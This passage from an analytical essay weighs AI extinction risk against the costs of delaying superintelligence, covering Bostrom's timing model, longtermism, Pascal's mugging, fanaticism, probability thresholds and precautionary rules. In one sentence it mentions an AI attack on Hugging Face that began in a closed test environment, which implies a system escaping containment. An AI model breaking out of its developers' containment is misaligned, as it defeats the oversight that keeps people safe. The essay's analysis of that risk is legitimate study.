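It may still be better to delay AI until it is safer. Bostrom calculates how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk by a tenth each year. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, people should launch the AI immediately. If it starts at 20 per cent, they should wait about eight months, and if it starts at 50 per cent, more than nine years. Discounting future years of life at 3 per cent lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years, because life in the distant future then counts for less.

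These waits are probably too short. The model assumes that everyone has a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which gives a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. But 62 million deaths among 8.2 billion people is about 0.76 per cent a year, because most people alive are far from old age. Using that rate in the same formula lengthens the best wait from a starting risk of 20 per cent from eight months to about 11 years. The true answer would be somewhat lower, because people age while they wait, but it would still be years.

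Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many of the cases he considers, he recommends developing it quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it. This makes sense if the developer can contain the system during the pause. Developers cannot assume they can, because the attack on Hugging Face began in a closed test environment.

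People would also disagree about when to launch because they have different amounts to lose. Someone who is dying or very poor has more to gain from an early launch than someone young, healthy and comfortable, so Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favors moving faster. But a 70-year-old may care more about her grandchildren's survival than about her own chance of living for centuries. A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom thinks love for children and love for parents may roughly cancel out, but this leaves out the wish for humanity to continue.

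In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so he has less time to wait than most people, but he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

A pause could also backfire, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this might happen. Development might move to military programmes or to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. A temporary pause might become permanent, and everyone would lose the benefits of AI. Bostrom says his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy. They also leave out people not yet born.

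### Adding future generations

Parfit thought extinction would be much worse than a disaster with survivors because it would prevent all later generations from existing. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 100 million births a year, 100 trillion people would be born in that time. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would then allow 100 million more people to live, in expectation. That is about 12 times the 8.2 million present lives saved by a reduction of one in 1,000.

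The argument holds only if the future population would be enormous, people's lives would be good on the whole, and more good lives make the world better. Many people reject the last claim. They think it matters that people who exist are happy, but that nobody loses anything by never being born.

Shulman and Thornley also think that voters in a democracy would not put up with a government that acted on this argument for long. Such a government might have to build permanent underground colonies, pay scientists to stop working on slightly risky technologies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. Shulman and Thornley therefore advise longtermists to campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, which they believe would reduce existential risk almost as much.

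The philosopher David Thorstad questions the size of the numbers. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, argues that people who think humanity is in great danger should put a lower value on reducing the danger in any one period. Suppose the chance of extinction is r in every century. Humanity can then expect to last 1/r centuries, so a measure that lowers the risk in this century alone adds

extra years = cut in risk × 100 ÷ r

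If the risk of extinction, r, is 0.1 per cent per century, cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points adds 100 years to humanity's expected future. If r is 20 per cent, the same cut adds only half a year, because something else will probably kill everyone soon afterwards. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century.

The usual reply is that the danger is high now but will soon fall to a very low level, a view philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis. A well-controlled superintelligence might lower the danger by protecting people from engineered viruses and wars. If the risk fell to one in 100,000 per century after this one, humanity could expect to last another 10 million years, and lowering this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points would add 10,000 years on average. Thorstad doubts that the hypothesis has good support. Even if it has only a 1 per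 cent chance of being true, the same reduction would still add about 100 years on average, but the argument would then depend on an unlikely case.

Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, identifies three errors that inflate such calculations. The first is to treat a measure as lowering the total risk over all future time when it affects only the next few decades. For humanity to have even a one in a million chance of surviving for a billion years, the average risk would have to stay below about 1.4 in a million per century. The second is to leave out other disasters that might happen later. The third is to assume that the population will grow to the largest size its environment can support, although people in rich countries have been having fewer children.

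*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. It also cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought that Stern's extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year was at least ten times too high. At Stern's rate humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years, and at a tenth of it about 10,000. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect the average, about 5,500 years. A constant risk of about 0.018 per cent a year would give the same expected future, and that risk is much closer to Ng's 0.01 per cent than to Stern's 0.1 per cent. The longer expected future makes preventing extinction several times more valuable than at Stern's rate, but it does not produce the astronomical numbers that Thorstad criticises.

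Thorstad's objections damage the claim that preventing extinction outweighs every other good cause. He accepts that preventing extinction may still be valuable, and his argument does not reduce the 8.2 million expected lives at stake among people who already exist.

Counting future generations also makes a delay matter much less, because a year is a tiny part of a future that may last thousands or millions of years. In 2003 Bostrom himself argued that, on this view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. But McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a delay also prolongs exposure to other dangers that superintelligence might remove, such as engineered viruses. Waiting therefore helps only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than those dangers add.

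Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics and nuclear war at about 3.1 per cent over a century, or roughly 0.03 per cent a year. If superintelligence would remove both dangers, a longtermist should accept delaying it by a year if the delay lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.03 percentage points. Someone who counts only living people, and expects AI to end all other deaths, should accept the delay only if it lowers the risk by about 25 times as much.

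## Can a probability be too small or too uncertain to act on?

In an expected value calculation, a large enough prize makes up for any probability, however small. Someone who applied this literally would give all their money to a stranger who told an absurd story about a large enough prize. Some critics think people who worry about extinction from AI are making the same mistake. Others object that the expected value can't be calculated because nobody knows the probability.

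### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky describes a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. Even a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the three below it, would equal a much smaller number than his. You are almost certain that he is lying. But even if the chance that he isn't were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1, multiplying his number by that chance would hardly reduce it.

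Even if bigger threats are less believable, a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks under the usual mathematical versions of Occam's razor. These make a claim less probable only as its shortest description gets longer, and a very short description can specify a gigantic number. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that reasoned this way would neglect everything on Earth for the sake of such possibilities, and he had no solution.

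Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned the threat into an offer. His mugger has forgotten his gun, so he asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over the ten livres in his wallet in return for more money tomorrow. Pascal sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man will keep his promise, and the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal refuses, because he doubts that the man has 20,000 livres. The mugger then claims that he can magically give Pascal extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that he can and will do so at 1 in 10 quadrillion. Ten livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion days:

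(1 ÷ 10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion − 1 = 99 days

Pascal admits that he can see "no flaw in your mathematics" and gives him the wallet.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post thought the chances cancel out, because paying the mugger might be as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. Similarly, typing a certain row of letters might set off a disaster in some other world, but so might not typing them. Another reader replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. When the number of deaths is as large as the mugger's, even a minute imbalance is enough to favor paying.

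### Accepting the gamble

Philosophers use the word fanaticism for the view that a large enough prize justifies any sacrifice, however small the chance of winning it. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends this view in his paper *In defence of fanaticism*, though he admits how bad it sounds. In his main example, you can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria with certainty or to fund research with perhaps one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of letting infinitely many happy people live in the distant future. A fanatic would fund the research and let the person die.

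Wilkinson thinks that rejecting fanaticism has even worse consequences. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates one of them. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent. He then offers a hundred years with a probability of 99.8 per cent, and so on, always multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After ten trades you have a 99 per cent chance of ten billion years. After 50,000 trades your chance of getting anything is below 1 in 10²¹, so you will almost certainly die that night.

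To avoid this, you have to either refuse, at some point, a trade that offers ten times as much for a very slightly lower chance, or deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. You could justify refusing by saying that there is a limit to how good any outcome can be. But then the value of saving more lives could depend on how close the world already is to that limit. Wilkinson objects that people choosing between two charities today might need to find out how many happy lives there were in ancient Egypt.

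He also distrusts the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people judge small probabilities badly. For example, jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match is 1 in 100 as when it is 1 in a million. This is a good reason to doubt the intuition, but also a reason to doubt the tiny probabilities that a fanatic has to estimate.

Fanaticism also leads to strange choices. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen illustrates this with an old puzzle called the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss creates two happy lives, on the second four, on the third eight, and so on. Each possible result adds one life to the expected total, so the expected total is infinite. A fanatic would therefore value a ticket for this game above any number of lives it could produce. Whatever the result,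 she would pay to exchange it for a new ticket. Kosonen finds compelling arguments on both sides and concludes that the debate remains unsettled.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Bradley Monton argued in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Kosonen lists several proposed thresholds in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000. He took this to be a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, which sensible men of that age ignore. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is still high enough for Pascal to refuse the mugger, though he thinks reasonable people may choose different thresholds.

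A reader of the interview defended thresholds from experience. He said that as a child he believed accidentally breaking an atom would cause a nuclear explosion, and that without a threshold he would have spent his life trying not to move. Used this way, a threshold stops people from acting on numbers they have more or less made up.

But whether a risk is small enough to ignore depends on how people divide it up. Suppose the chance of extinction over the next century is 1 per cent. If the risk is the same in every hour, the chance that extinction happens between 1 and 2 pm on 4 January 2055 is about 1 in 88 million. Buffon would ignore the risk in that hour and, by the same reasoning, in every other hour of the century. Monton's threshold is lower, but the same thing happens if people divide the century into tenths of a millisecond. Kosonen calls it mad to ignore a high total risk for this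 reason, and doubts that the simple threshold rule can avoid this.

She also considers a rule that ranks possible outcomes from best to worst and ignores only the unlikely ones at either end. The rule avoids the problem of division, and it probably wouldn't ignore extinction, because some outcomes would be even worse. But someone who followed it could pay for things they could have kept for free. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who give a possibility zero probability will refuse every bet on it, even one that costs a penny and pays a fortune.

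### Is extinction from AI a case of this kind?

Most published estimates of the risk are far above these thresholds. Even the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project gave a median of 0.12 per cent by 2100, or about 1 in 830. That is 12 times Buffon's threshold and 12 trillion times the chance that Pascal gave the mugger. Someone who thinks, like Kaplan, that extinction from AI is about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow can still compare it to Pascal's mugging. But they then disagree with Hubinger about the size of the risk, and may agree with him about how to treat small probabilities.

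Nuclear regulators already act on risks as small as the sceptics' estimate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guideline is that the yearly chance of serious damage to a reactor's core should be below 1 in 10,000. For new designs, it also wants the chance of a large release of radioactivity to be below 1 in a million a year. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, which is about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is about half the chance of core damage that the guideline allows for one reactor, and core damage may not kill anyone, as in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

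The reactor figures have much better support because engineers calculate them from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, while the superforecasters relied on judgement. Even so, the calculations may be too optimistic. Power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 years worldwide. Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors that melted at Fukushima, there has been one serious core accident for every 4,000 years of operation, though most of these reactors did not have to meet the American guideline.

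Governments also responded to a small probability in the case of 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across discovered in December 2024. Astronomers calculated that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. When the chance passed 1 per cent in January 2025, the International Asteroid Warning Network issued a warning, as its rules required, and a group of space agencies began discussing what they could do. NASA's estimate reached 3.1 per cent on 18 February. Within a week, further observations had lowered it to a few thousandths of 1 per cent.

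The AI specialists in the tournament gave extinction almost the same probability, 3 per cent, although over a much longer period. At worst, the asteroid could have destroyed a city, and much of its possible path crossed oceans. But the response was mostly meetings and telescope time, so it is a better precedent for monitoring AI than for halting its development. Astronomers also knew that more observations would soon settle the question, whereas no comparable measurement could bring the estimates for AI close to zero within a week.

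### The chance of making a difference

Critics can accept that the danger is large and still object that any one person's chance of preventing it is tiny. What matters to someone deciding whether to act is

effect of an action = P(extinction without it) − P(extinction with it)

The chance that one person's action will affect humanity's future can be minute even if the chance of extinction is 10 per cent. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub wants one of Pascal's descendants to buy him a pint. The stranger appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long future and to the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it, so he doesn't need to claim magical powers.

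Kosonen considers this the strongest argument for ignoring extinction risks. In reply, she imagines an asteroid heading for the Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose there are 50,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance. If they all fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92 per cent. But if each crew applies Buffon's threshold to its own chance, nobody fires. A sensible rule would have to consider what the crews can do together, and people worried about AI can act together too.

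People wear seat belts for a similar reason, since the benefit on one journey is tiny but adds up over a lifetime. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts this but denies that it justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of a very large benefit. The distinction is good because putting on a seat belt takes almost no effort.

According to *Summary*, an outline of a paper by Kosonen, spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. This estimate is a judgement, but if it is right, the money would save 82,000 people now alive, in expectation, at about $12,000 each. That is roughly a thousandth of the value of a statistical life used in the United States. A probability of 1 in 100,000 is small enough to ignore by Buffon's threshold but not by Condorcet's. If the benefit were proportional to the money, one dollar would lower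 the risk by 1 in 100 trillion, which is 20 times Monton's threshold.

Attempts to reduce the risk can also increase it. Several people who feared superintelligence founded AI companies partly to make it safe, and critics accuse them of speeding up the race. If a programme has a 51 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 10,000 and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, it lowers the risk by only 1 in 500,000 on average. The objection to acting on small or uncertain probabilities is therefore strongest when somebody asks an individual to sacrifice a great deal for a tiny and uncertain effect. It is much weaker against action by governments, which can impose rules on every company in their countries and make agreements with one another.

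### When nobody knows the probability

Calculating an expected value requires a probability for each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to the standard theory, because people often have no good reason to choose one exact number.

Writing about climate change in 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that ignorance could make a danger more important. People with little experience of a danger can't tell how widely its possible outcomes vary, he reasoned, so they should not assume that the worst ones are vanishingly rare. Economists say such a danger has a fat tail, meaning that the probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse.

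A simplified version shows how his result, the dismal theorem, works. If η is 2, a fall in consumption to a fraction c of its present level reduces welfare by 1/c − 1 units. A fall to a tenth costs 9 units, and a fall to a hundredth costs 99. Suppose the first has a 1 in 100 chance, the second a 1 in 1,000 chance, and each further tenfold fall is ten times less likely. The expected loss is

0.09 + 0.099 + 0.0999 + …

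which grows without limit. It would then seem right to give up almost everything to prevent the disaster. If each further fall were 100 times less likely, the total would be only about 0.1.

Nordhaus objected that this result depends on special assumptions, including that losing the last of one's consumption is infinitely bad. People accept small risks of death for higher pay, so they do not treat death as infinitely bad. Weitzman knew that limiting the loss would make the answer finite, but said the answer would then depend heavily on where economists set the limit. Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, added that society faces several possible catastrophes and cannot spend most of its income on each. For extinction, people who count only those now alive already have a limit, because no more than 8.2 billion can die. Weitzman's result is still a good reason not to find a lack of data reassuring,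 but it cannot show that reducing the danger from AI is worth any price.

Others appeal to the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires governments to prevent a possible harm without waiting for proof. Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this rule would forbid every option when each carries some danger. Using the pesticide DDT may harm people and wildlife, but banning it may let malaria spread. Similarly, building a superintelligence might kill everyone, but not building it might leave people without protection from an engineered virus.

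Sunstein then proposed a narrower rule, the catastrophic harm precautionary principle. Its mildest form requires governments to fully account for the expected value of unlikely disasters. A stronger form adds a margin of safety, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. When officials cannot assign probabilities, he was willing to consider maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, provided it does not cost too much.

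But maximin ignores probabilities, so Pascal's mugger could exploit it even more easily than he exploits expected value. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits it to realistic outcomes, and to cases where people care little about the gains they would give up. The second condition would not hold for someone dying of a disease that superintelligence might cure.

### A government that cannot tell 0.1 per cent from 10 per cent

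Suppose the American government thinks the risk of extinction from AI could be anywhere between 0.1 and 10 per cent, and is considering a measure that would remove a twentieth of it. The measure would lower the risk by 1 in 20,000 at the bottom of the range and 1 in 200 at the top. With 340 million Americans and a value of $11.8 million per life, these are the most it could justify paying under different rules:

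| Rule | Highest justifiable cost |
|---|---|
| Expected value, with 0.1 and 10 per cent equally likely | $10 trillion |
| Expected value, with 0.1 per cent nine times as likely | $2.2 trillion |
| Assume the highest risk in the range | $20 trillion |
| Act only if every risk in the range justifies it | $200 billion |
| Ignore effects smaller than 1 in 10,000 | Nothing if the risk is 0.1 per cent, $20 trillion if it is 10 per cent |
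| Dismal theorem with no limit on the loss | Almost everything |

Sunstein's margin of safety would add some amount to each of the two expected value figures. Maximin gives no figure, because extinction is possible at both ends of the range. Under maximin, the government should stop development unless stopping could also lead to something as bad, in which case maximin would give no reason to prefer either choice. The largest sums should not be taken literally, because $20 trillion is about two-thirds of the country's yearly GDP.

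If the measure cost $10 billion, the most that Shulman and Thornley proposed for AI, every rule that gives a figure would support it, except the threshold rule at the bottom of the range. But if the measure removed only one part in 2,000 of the danger, it would be worth $2 billion at a probability of 0.1 per cent and $200 billion at 10 per cent, so the rules would disagree even about spending $10 billion.

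They disagree more often about measures with large drawbacks, such as a long delay. If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, then for a year's delay to be worthwhile for people now alive, it has to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.076 percentage points. A delay that removed a twentieth of the risk would lower it by 0.5 points if the risk is 10 per cent, but by only 0.005 points if the risk is 0.1 per cent. It would therefore be very useful for the government to find out which figure is closer to the truth, but it may not find out in time if companies keep building more powerful systems while it investigates.
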